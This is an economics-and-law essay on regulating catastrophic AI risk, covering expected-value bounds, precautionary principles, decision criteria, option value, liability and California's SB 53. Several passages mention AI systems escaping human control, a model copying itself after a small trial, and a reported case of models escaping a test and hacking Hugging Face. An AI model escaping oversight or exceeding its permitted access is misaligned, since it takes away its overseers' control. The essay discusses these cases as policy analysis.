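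It is therefore hard to take 1 in 100,000 seriously as a limit on acceptable risk. Jones's calibration has better support, but it comes from studies of ordinary risks to individuals and may not apply to extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety. With logarithmic utility, people in their model would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, their consumption would still return to its starting level in about seven years. They would pay so much partly because AI is about to make them very rich. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but they calculate only what people would pay to remove the risk completely.

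### When the upside is extreme too

In Jones's model with logarithmic utility, an AI that delivered infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. This is the reverse of the dismal theorem, because an unlimited gain dominates the calculation instead of an unlimited loss. If both are allowed, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If only one tail is cut off, the other dominates, so the choice of which tail to cut determines the conclusion.

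Large stakes therefore don't automatically favour regulation. Suppose Jones's AI would halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. Among 330 million Americans, each year of delay would mean about 1.65 million more deaths. A rule that delayed the AI by a year would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to offset those deaths. A rule that delayed it by a week would need to lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, so the comparison depends heavily on whether a law like SB 53 slows development at all. Critics who use this argument also need evidence that AI will save those lives, since the halved death rate is as much an assumption as the extinction risk.

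### Why several good bargains can add up to a bad one

AI is not the only possible source of catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting on its own, even when every number is known. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a project is too small to affect the whole economy, but preventing a major catastrophe may be expensive enough to leave people poorer, which makes the next sacrifice more painful.

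Suppose three independent dangers each have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and averting any one of them takes 40 percent of remaining consumption. Suppose also that utility is 101 − 1/c for survivors, where c is consumption, and zero if everyone dies. This is Weitzman's function with λ = 100.

| Dangers averted | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
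| None | 100% | 97.0% | 97.03 |
| One | 60% | 98.0% | 97.36 |
| Two | 36% | 99.0% | 97.24 |
| All three | 21.6% | 100% | 96.37 |

Averting any one of the three dangers is better than doing nothing, but averting all three is worse. A separate report on each danger could therefore be correct to recommend action, even though following all three recommendations would be a mistake.

This is a serious objection to adopting Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 percent for AI and then similar programmes for pandemics and nuclear war, but it has little force against cheap rules. A law that costs $200 million a year takes less than 0.001 percent of American output, so a legislature could pass a hundred such laws without making the next one noticeably harder to afford.

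## Precaution as a basis for rules without known probabilities

An expected-value calculation requires a probability, and there is no widely accepted estimate for an AI catastrophe. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under uncertainty. These rules permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is.

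In 1991, when the evidence for human-caused warming was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the same argument about AI.

### What each version requires

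The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective action. They can still reject a measure for other reasons, such as that it wouldn't work or that a cheaper one would work as well.

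Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle permits states to act or obliges them to. James Crawford, a leading authority on international law, thought it could justify regulating without clear evidence. Judge Cançado Trindade of the International Court of Justice thought it could also create a duty to regulate. If the principle only permits regulation, it helps a government defend its rules in a trade dispute, but it gives nobody grounds for complaint against a government that does nothing.

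Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out an activity. That person has to show that it is safe, whereas normally someone who wants to restrict it would have to show that it is dangerous. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that if people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". A Hawaii bill quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* would have applied this kind of rule to AI.

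One judge defended the shift by arguing that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. This is a good reason to make AI developers disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to make them prove safety, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster, and the strong form, taken literally, would therefore ban such models.

According to *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), nearly every version of the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". That fairly describes the strong forms but not the Rio Declaration. It doesn't fit SB 53 either, since a developer can release a model without the state's permission. California's vetoed SB 1047 was somewhere in between, since it would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and to take reasonable care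 to prevent it, before releasing the model.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005) but proposed his own "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". As Druzin and colleagues describe it, the principle applies when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability. Regulators should then allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of achieving it.

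Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014) proposed a narrower but stricter version of the precautionary principle. Under their version, if people suspect that an action could cause severe harm worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. They wanted to apply this to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to nuclear power stations, whose accidents they considered local. They would leave local dangers to ordinary risk management.

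Their reason is that averages mislead when one outcome is ruin. Suppose someone with $1,000 repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the money and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.2, so after ten bets it is about $6,190. But the chance of having any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

In the same way, a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction, repeated 5,000 times, leaves less than a 1 percent chance of survival. That calculation assumes the risk stays roughly constant. If the first generation of AI models carried a 1 percent risk and each later generation carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many generations followed. The ruin argument is much stronger against an industry whose products are becoming more dangerous than against one that is learning to make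 them safe.

### Three criteria and one table

Decision theorists have more exact rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Minimax regret looks at how much one could wish one had chosen differently. For each option and each way the world might turn out,

regret = best payoff available in that situation − payoff of the chosen option

and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

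Suppose a legislature can leave the next generation of AI models alone, require testing that would limit any damage, or ban them. The table shows invented payoffs in billions of dollars. The expected values assume a 10 percent chance that the models are dangerous.

| Option | Models are safe | Models are dangerous | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −120 | 78 | −120 | 120 |
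| Testing | 80 | −50 | 67 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A legislature would choose no rule if it maximised expected value, the ban if it used maximin, and testing if it used minimax regret. Testing would leave it $20 billion worse off than with the best choice if the models were safe, and $50 billion worse off if they were dangerous.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it would still choose the ban if safe models were worth $100 trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who took it seriously could never cross a street. Minimax regret is less extreme, but its choice can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the legislature could also subsidise a crash programme that would gain $220 billion if the models were safe and lose $2 trillion if they were dangerous. None of the three criteria would select the programme, but adding it changes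 the choice under minimax regret from testing to no rule. Testing now falls further short of the best option if the models are safe, which raises its largest regret to $140 billion, while the largest regret from having no rule stays at $120 billion.

Minimax regret also stops being a compromise when the disaster is large enough. If the losses in the "dangerous" column were 100 times larger, testing would have a regret of 5,000 and the ban would still have a regret of 100, so minimax regret would favour the ban, as maximin does. Expected value would favour no rule if the chance of danger were below about 0.28 percent, testing between 0.28 and 1.6 percent, and the ban above that. People who can't say which of these ranges the chance falls in have good reason to look for a criterion that doesn't require a probability.

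### Why maximin rejects many safety laws

SB 53 is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, but it can't rule one out. Suppose a rule costs $20 billion a year and halves the chance of a $12 trillion disaster. The worst outcome is a $12 trillion loss without the rule and the same loss plus $20 billion with it, so the rule fails under maximin. It would fail even if it cost a dollar. A supporter who defends a modest AI law by pointing to the worst case is relying on a criterion that can justify only measures that make the worst case impossible or less bad.

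Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) developed a version that avoids this problem. One takes the range of probabilities that seem reasonable, works out each option's expected value at the probability least favourable to it, and chooses the option that does best. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. At 10 percent, in billions of dollars,

no rule: −0.10 × 12,000 = −1,200

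rule: −0.05 × 12,000 − 20 = −620

The rule is now the better choice, and it would be as long as the top of the range was above a third of a percent. In a case like this, the method amounts to a break-even analysis at the pessimistic end of the range, so whoever sets that upper limit will often determine the result.

### The argument for AI rules, premise by premise

A precautionary case for an AI rule needs four premises:

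1. The harm would be catastrophic.
2. Its probability is not negligible, but nobody can pin it down.
3. The rule would reduce the danger.
4. The rule's own worst case is tolerable.

The premise about catastrophe is true of only some of the harms that SB 53 covers. A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property would meet the legal definition, but countries recover from hurricanes that cost far more. Druzin and colleagues rely on the most extreme case, in which an AI system whose goals conflict with ours permanently escapes human control. They contrast this with climate change, which allows some trial and error. The precautionary argument is much weaker for a milder failure they also describe, in which a system behaves badly but people can still correct it.

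The premise that the probability is "not negligible" needs some evidence, or any fear will qualify. If the evidence is good enough to give a reliable number, a legislature can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. AI seems to fall between these cases. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, agreed with a departing colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent. These opinions show that informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't establish its probability.

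International tribunals have sometimes accepted a similar standard. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The premise can therefore hold without a consensus about AI. It can also hold if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to use, because a precautionary argument needs only a credible danger. But if a respected minority is enough, many dangers will qualify, so the argument depends more on its other premises.

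The premise that the rule would help often gets the least attention. A remedy isn't effective just because the danger is frightening, and the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to expect early action to work better. Developers build many products on the same few AI models, so one fault can spread through all of them. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before the disease has spread, when nobody yet has complete information. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken even as the evidence improves.

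The comparison supports acting early only if the measure works. Closing a border keeps infected people out, which is a short and well-understood mechanism. A disclosure law works through a longer chain of steps, any of which can fail, so a legislature could act early and still accomplish very little.

Rules differ in whether their own worst case is tolerable. The most likely bad outcome of a reporting law is that a handful of rich companies waste money on paperwork. A long ban could be much worse. If AI would halve the American death rate, as in one of Jones's scenarios, each year of delay would mean about 1.65 million more deaths.

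It is therefore hard to satisfy both of the last two premises. A stricter rule is more likely to reduce the danger, but it could also do more harm in the worst case. Precaution supports a rule most clearly when someone can explain how it would prevent a disaster and show that it would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Supporters of SB 53 have a good argument that it would do little harm, but they still have to show how much it would reduce the danger.

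### Risks on both sides

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that regulation carries risks too. A principle that forbids anything potentially dangerous would mean "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". An agency that delays a new drug because of possible side effects also endangers the patients who need it. If both banning AI and not banning it could lead to human extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

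Critics describe several ways rules could do harm. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (Huddleston 2026), a Cato Institute post, warns that policy preventing competitive American open-source models would damage the country's position in AI. That bears on catastrophic risk if the companies that take the lead are less careful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the assumption that rapid technological change requires rapid lawmaking. Lawfare published a related warning that early mistakes in AI law would remain obstacles long after the technology had changed, and a recommendation that legislators limit how long such laws last.

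In the Cato Institute podcast *AI must we act now*, the economist John Cochrane blames vague fears for shutting off nuclear power for a generation, which he thinks left the world with a climate problem and expensive electricity. He also says Europe's resistance to genetically modified food has helped keep vitamin-enriched rice from children in poorer countries. Nuclear power is a good example of precaution against one danger making another worse. But the fears were not all vague, since reactors had melted down. High construction costs also held the industry back.

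The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportionate. This means that the version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it, and that people should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass this test. In practice, this requires fixing one standard of evidence and one level of harm, then applying both to the danger and to the remedy.

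If precaution applies whenever some qualified people consider a catastrophe possible, it would count both for and against a national pause. Without a pause, an AI might escape human control, but a pause might let careless foreign developers take the lead and cause a disaster. A stricter standard might require a plausible mechanism, with evidence for at least some of its steps. Precaution could still count against a long pause in one country, because it is easy to see how the pause would help foreign competitors. It probably would not count against a reporting law, since publishing a safety framework is unlikely to make a company lose its lead. Critics of the law would have to argue that it will grow into something more restrictive, and provide evidence for that step too.

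Another objection is that precaution invites action on any disaster that someone can imagine. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) answers this by limiting when people may use maximin. Following John Rawls, he requires that they lack reliable probabilities, that they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could have unacceptable results. He adds that the threats must be realistic, which rules out disasters that are merely imaginable. AI developers' fears about their own products seem to meet this last condition.

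For AI, the condition about gains is the difficult one to meet. A person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add to medicine, so Gardiner's principle gives little support to a ban that sacrifices those gains. It gives more support to a rule that keeps most of them. But maximin doesn't favour a rule that only lowers the chance of disaster, so a supporter of such a rule would also need something like Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin.

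### The dispute over a legal duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce AI's existential risk, a stronger claim than most supporters of precaution make. They base this on the precautionary principle and on the right to life in human rights treaties. They criticize, among others, John McGinnis, a law professor who wrote in 2022 that there was "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain, that experts don't agree that the danger exists, and that regulators will know more later.

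Druzin and colleagues reply that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution but leaves out Sunstein's exception for catastrophes, and that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from calling for a cost-benefit analysis. Both points are right, but they don't fully answer McGinnis. A government can use cost-effectiveness to find the least costly way to reach a given level of safety, but it still has to choose that level, and the benefits it would give up are relevant to that choice.

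It is also uncertain whether there is a legal duty to take precautions. Druzin and colleagues cite tribunals that have required precaution over seabed mining and greenhouse gases, but they acknowledge that some lawyers think the precautionary principle applies only to the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel said that the principle's general legal status was still debated. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so the duty would reach AI developers only through national laws.

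Their most demanding proposal, that nobody should market AI products until people fully understand the potential adverse effects, also has the least legal support. They concede that reversing the burden of proof has not won enough international backing, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. A better precedent for a law like SB 53 is *Tătar v. Romania*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. California's requirements are much closer to those duties than to a ban.

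Druzin and colleagues also accept that competition traps companies and countries in an arms race that none of them can stop alone. They propose a duty to cooperate, citing an order requiring Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. Cooperation would answer the objection about careless competitors if the main AI powers took part, but until they do, the objection still counts against costly measures by one country.

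### Think tanks in the autumn of 2026

The Cato Institute's writers are sceptical of catastrophe but don't all oppose regulation. In September, Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. After the November elections, Londono (2026) saw a chance in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch regulation that addresses "core concerns". Londono also wrote in the Washington Examiner that a light touch need not mean doing nothing, and that the government should avoid rigid rules that could smother AI before people fully understand its benefits. This is close to a precautionary argument, but with unknown benefits in place of unknown harms. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments should at least take the other seriously.

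Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real*, a collection from September 2026, brought together scholars from across the institution to discuss AI's risks and the regulation needed to prevent them. In a contribution on the same theme, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants to make sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. One can accept this goal without accepting any particular estimate of the danger, since a company may neglect a small risk to other people as easily as a large one. An earlier Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understood the existential threat.

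### What "We Must Act Now" asks for

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, reported it as a call for policymakers to address AI's risks more directly. The text is about the economy, though its title sounds like a plea for precaution against catastrophe. The risk it names is "large-scale job displacement", the Associated Press reported. The signatories call for studying the economics of transformative AI and building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society", according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement doesn't propose a particular law, so it does not endorse SB 53.

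The statement's reasoning does resemble the Rio Declaration's. In the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In August, Basharzad's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* took the opposite position, objecting that the statement's predictions all depend on the word "could" and that AI's effects had yet to show up clearly in employment or productivity. He would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He also quotes the statement as calling on people to "create" guardrails but leaves out its call to understand the economics first, which makes the statement sound more interventionist than it is.

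Basharzad's position on jobs is reasonable, though not obviously right. Governments publish employment figures every month, AI will probably not eliminate most jobs overnight, and a legislature can help people who have already lost work. Korinek could answer that new institutions take years to build. But neither is discussing an irreversible harm, so Basharzad's rule can't simply carry over to human extinction, where clear evidence of widespread harm would come too late to help.

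Basharzad and Cochrane also ask what market failure would justify intervention. For catastrophic risk, the standard answer in economics is that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. A company with $100 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster, even if it knows the probability exactly.

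## Option value when harm cannot be undone

Critics of AI laws often want legislatures to wait for evidence before regulating, and many supporters want developers to wait before releasing dangerous models. Economists' theory of when waiting is worthwhile can support either position.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to log an old forest. Logging can't be undone, but a forest left standing can still be logged next year. If people will know more by then, leaving it standing is worth more than its expected payoff based on today's knowledge, because they can act on what they learn. This extra worth is the option value of the reversible choice, and someone who ignores it will log too many forests.

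### A two-period example

Suppose an AI model yields $100 million in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of $1,500 million. In millions, deploying it now is worth

2 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,500 = 50

Suppose also that the developer will learn after one period whether the model is dangerous. Waiting and then deploying only a safe model is worth

0.90 × 100 = 90

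Without that news, waiting would be worth nothing. Deployment in the second period would yield 100 against an expected loss of 150, so a developer who waited would never deploy. A developer who forgets that news is coming compares 50 from deploying now with 0 from waiting, and deploys. One who remembers compares 50 with 90, and waits. The news adds 90 to the value of waiting, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Many later economists use the term for the difference of 40 between being free to wait, worth 90, and having to decide now, worth 50. This second measure is useful for policy because it is the most that anyone should give up for the chance to wait.

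If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, waiting is better when

100 × (1 − p) > 200 − 1,500p

which holds when p is above about 7.1 percent. Above 13.3 percent, deploying now loses money on average, so nobody needs option value to reject it. Option value changes the decision only between those two figures.

The result also depends on how people learn whether the model is dangerous. If they can find out only by deploying it, waiting has no value and deploying now is the better choice, even though the danger is as large and as irreversible as before.

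Irreversibility matters as well. Suppose the developer could avoid half of the loss by withdrawing a dangerous model after one period. Deploying now would then be worth

100 + 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 750 = 115

which beats waiting even if waiting reveals the truth.

Option value differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse developer might turn down a gamble worth 50 on average because one outcome is so bad, and would do so whether or not more information was coming. The developer in the example cares only about averages and waits only because more information is coming. Option value also differs from precaution, which is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Calculating option value requires the 10 percent probability, and the calculation gives the developer a reason to stop waiting once it is unlikely to learn anything more.

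### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology, in proportion to the technology's capability, and some sectors could not switch back. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so any caution comes from irreversibility and learning.

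Let N and O be the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains now. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the permanent loss from getting stuck, including the old technology's output and the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output, α.

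Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so sectors with little potential for damage should switch early and the others later. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and expect a disaster, if there is one, to take 20 years on average. Half of the affected sectors would get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With a 4 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth in the old technology, their formula gives these results:

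| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. One reason is that its damage also grows faster. Damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, at the lower growth rate and $500 at the higher one. The other reason is that a short delay loses little of the benefits' total value when most of them lie far in the future.

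The direction of this result is more believable than the number of years. The result holds only if damage grows with capability and exceeds the benefits. Growth must also stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the future becomes infinitely valuable. The growth rate used, 3.8 percent, is already very close to the 4 percent limit, so the model cannot be applied to the 30 percent growth that Growiec and Prettner considered.

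Private firms switch too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would fix both problems. Suppose a disaster would cost society three times a sector's output but cost the sector's firms only 1.7 times that output. At 2.6 percent growth, the tax would start at about 45 percent of the sector's output and fall to about 19 percent after 20 years without a disaster.

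A government would need to know a great deal to set such taxes. A single tax rate for every sector is easier to set, but it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt it when they choose, while keeping the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation, but a government that doesn't know which sectors are most dangerous could still choose a bad version.

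### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors use AI. The economist Joshua Gans calls this lab learning. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) examines what happens if people can discover AI's harms only by using it.

Suppose using AI throughout the economy for one period brings benefits of b = 100 and, if AI is harmful, damage of d = 500. Without any learning, AI is worth using if the probability of harm, μ, is below 20 percent. Now suppose full use for one period would reveal any harm, and people could then stop. With a probability of 25 percent, using AI everywhere is worth

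(100 − 0.25 × 500) + 0.75 × 100 = 50

The first period loses 25 on average, but it buys information worth more than that. If β is the weight on the second period, full use is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

which is 33 percent if β is 1. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he starts from give a plus.)

If people can't stop using AI once they have started, the best choice is often partial use. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. With the same numbers, the chance to learn from early use means that an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 15 percent should begin with about 71 percent of the economy instead of all of it. For the same reason, a mild pessimist at 21 percent should begin with about 47 percent instead of none.

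Both kinds of learning are relevant to catastrophic AI risk. Testers can find out whether an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon. Gans points out, using the examples of schools and social media, that it is much harder to find out in a laboratory how millions of people will adapt to a model. Laboratory tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

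A small trial can get around the problem if the harm is proportional to use. In the two-period example, suppose deploying the model to a tenth of its customers would reveal the truth at a tenth of the yield and a tenth of the risk. The trial would be worth

10 − 0.10 × 150 + 0.90 × 100 = 85

compared with 50 for full deployment. But if a dangerous model would cause the whole loss even in a small trial, for example by escaping and copying itself, the trial is worth

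10 + 100 − 0.10 × 1,500 = −40

(The developer would deploy fully in the second period anyway, because it would have nothing more to lose.) Learning from use is therefore a good reason to release AI that might cause many small harms, but a poor reason to release AI that might escape human control.

### Liability instead of bans

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares policies for an economy with two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. Scientists choose which one to improve, and people learn about a technology's harms by using it. If a technology's basic version is worth 100, its advanced version is worth 200, and each version causes 150 of harm, then using the basic version loses 50 but using the advanced one gains 50. More research on a harmful technology can therefore make sense, and a ban would prevent that research.

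In this model, banning research on a technology known to be harmful is worse than banning its use. A tax equal to the harm is at least as good as a ban on use, and making users liable for any harm after it occurs is at least as good as the tax. Liability does well partly because the comparison limits the tax to technologies that have already proved harmful, whereas the threat of liability also discourages people from using a technology that may prove harmful later. Gans shows that, under some further assumptions, a tax on expected harm could do as well as any other policy.

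Gans also notes that liability is limited because users can't pay more than they have, so they don't worry enough about very large harms. He adds that the case for a ban becomes stronger when the harm exceeds even the advanced version's benefits. Both points apply to a catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Gans's ranking is a serious argument against banning AI over ordinary harms such as misinformation, but it has much less force against rules aimed at disasters that no company could pay for.

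### Irreversible costs of waiting

Delay has permanent effects too. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A lead over foreign competitors may also be hard to win back. In the two-period example, waiting is still better if these losses come to 30, since 90 − 30 is more than 50, but deploying now is better if they come to 60.

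Laws are also hard to undo, and this gives legislatures their own reason to wait. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that regulation tends to be stickier than people expect, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is, a law would save 1,000 in each of two periods. The law costs 60 per period, and everyone will learn the truth after the first. The legislature has three choices:

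permanent law now: 2 × (0.10 × 1,000 − 60) = 80

wait, then legislate if the danger is real: 0.10 × (1,000 − 60) = 94

temporary law now, renewed if the danger is real: 40 + 94 = 134

A permanent law passes the ordinary cost-benefit test but is still the worst of the three options. The temporary law is best because it gives protection at once without committing anyone for the second period. In practice, a legislature may renew a temporary law out of habit, and companies can't recover what they have already spent on compliance. Still, an expiry date answers much of the objection that laws are irreversible.

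The same reasoning applies to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have been hard for Congress to reverse and Congress was unlikely to put federal rules in its place.

If a new law makes the future harder to predict, investors may also put off deals until the rules are clearer. Some of the fall in European venture deals after the GDPR could be such delay, which would help explain why Jia, Jin and Wagman found a larger effect at first than later.

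When both regulating and not regulating have irreversible effects, option value does not always favor the same choice. It depends on which effects are larger, how soon new information will arrive and whether that information would change the decision.

### Epstein's condition

Even when only one effect is irreversible, theory doesn't always recommend caution. Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing and the irreversible option leaves nothing to decide later. New information then can't help someone who has already taken that option, so the prospect of learning more can only favour waiting. But many real choices are about how much to do, such as how widely to deploy a model, and for those the result is less clear.

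Larry Epstein worked out a more general condition in 1980. Let x be the amount deployed now, π what people will believe after the news, and J(x, π) the best result they can achieve from then on. Better news makes beliefs more spread out, because people end up more confident one way or the other. The effect on today's choice depends on the slope ∂J/∂x, the later value of deploying slightly more now:

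- if the slope is concave in π, spreading out beliefs lowers its average, so people should deploy less now;
- if it is convex, they should deploy more now;
- if it is neither, the answer depends on the details.

For example, Gollier, Jullien and Treich studied pollution that builds up over time. They showed in 2000 that, with the utility function Weitzman used, the prospect of better science justifies polluting less today only if the function's curvature, η, is below 1. At Weitzman's preferred value of 2, it justifies polluting more, because people can cut back later if the news is bad and so have less reason to cut pollution now as a precaution. Whether expecting to know more soon is a reason to go slowly therefore depends on assumptions about the problem.

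### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They think AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that governments need years to build expertise. They recommend, among other things:

- reporting requirements, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
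- government testing of models and better pay for technical staff;
- stronger security against the theft of models;
- rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update.

California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why they want flexible definitions. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

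They call the proposal radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. In their view, even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That doesn't follow without an estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 5 percent chance of lowering the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is

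0.05 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $500 million

If every American life were at stake, the same programme would be worth about $1.65 trillion, so the case for it still depends on the assumed loss.

Their stronger argument is that most of these measures would burden companies very little. Reporting rules proposed under the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months. But preparation alone doesn't stop a disaster that comes before the government is ready, so the strategy works best if there is some warning.

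A more basic objection is that governments may use their new powers badly. Suppose a power to shut down AI models costs 10 to set up, and there is a 10 percent chance of an emergency in which it would save 300. It is then worth 0.10 × 300 − 10 = 20. But suppose that if no emergency occurs, there is a 20 percent chance that officials will shut down a safe model anyway, at a cost of 200. The expected cost of misuse is

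0.90 × 0.20 × 200 = 36

and the power is now worth −16. In textbook models an option is never worth less than nothing, because its holder uses it only when that pays. Nobody can assume this of governments. Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They point to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using emergency and national security powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

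### California's shutdown and self-improvement proposals

In November 2026, by contrast, California governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency, according to his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations also include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, had promised to move quickly on legislation.

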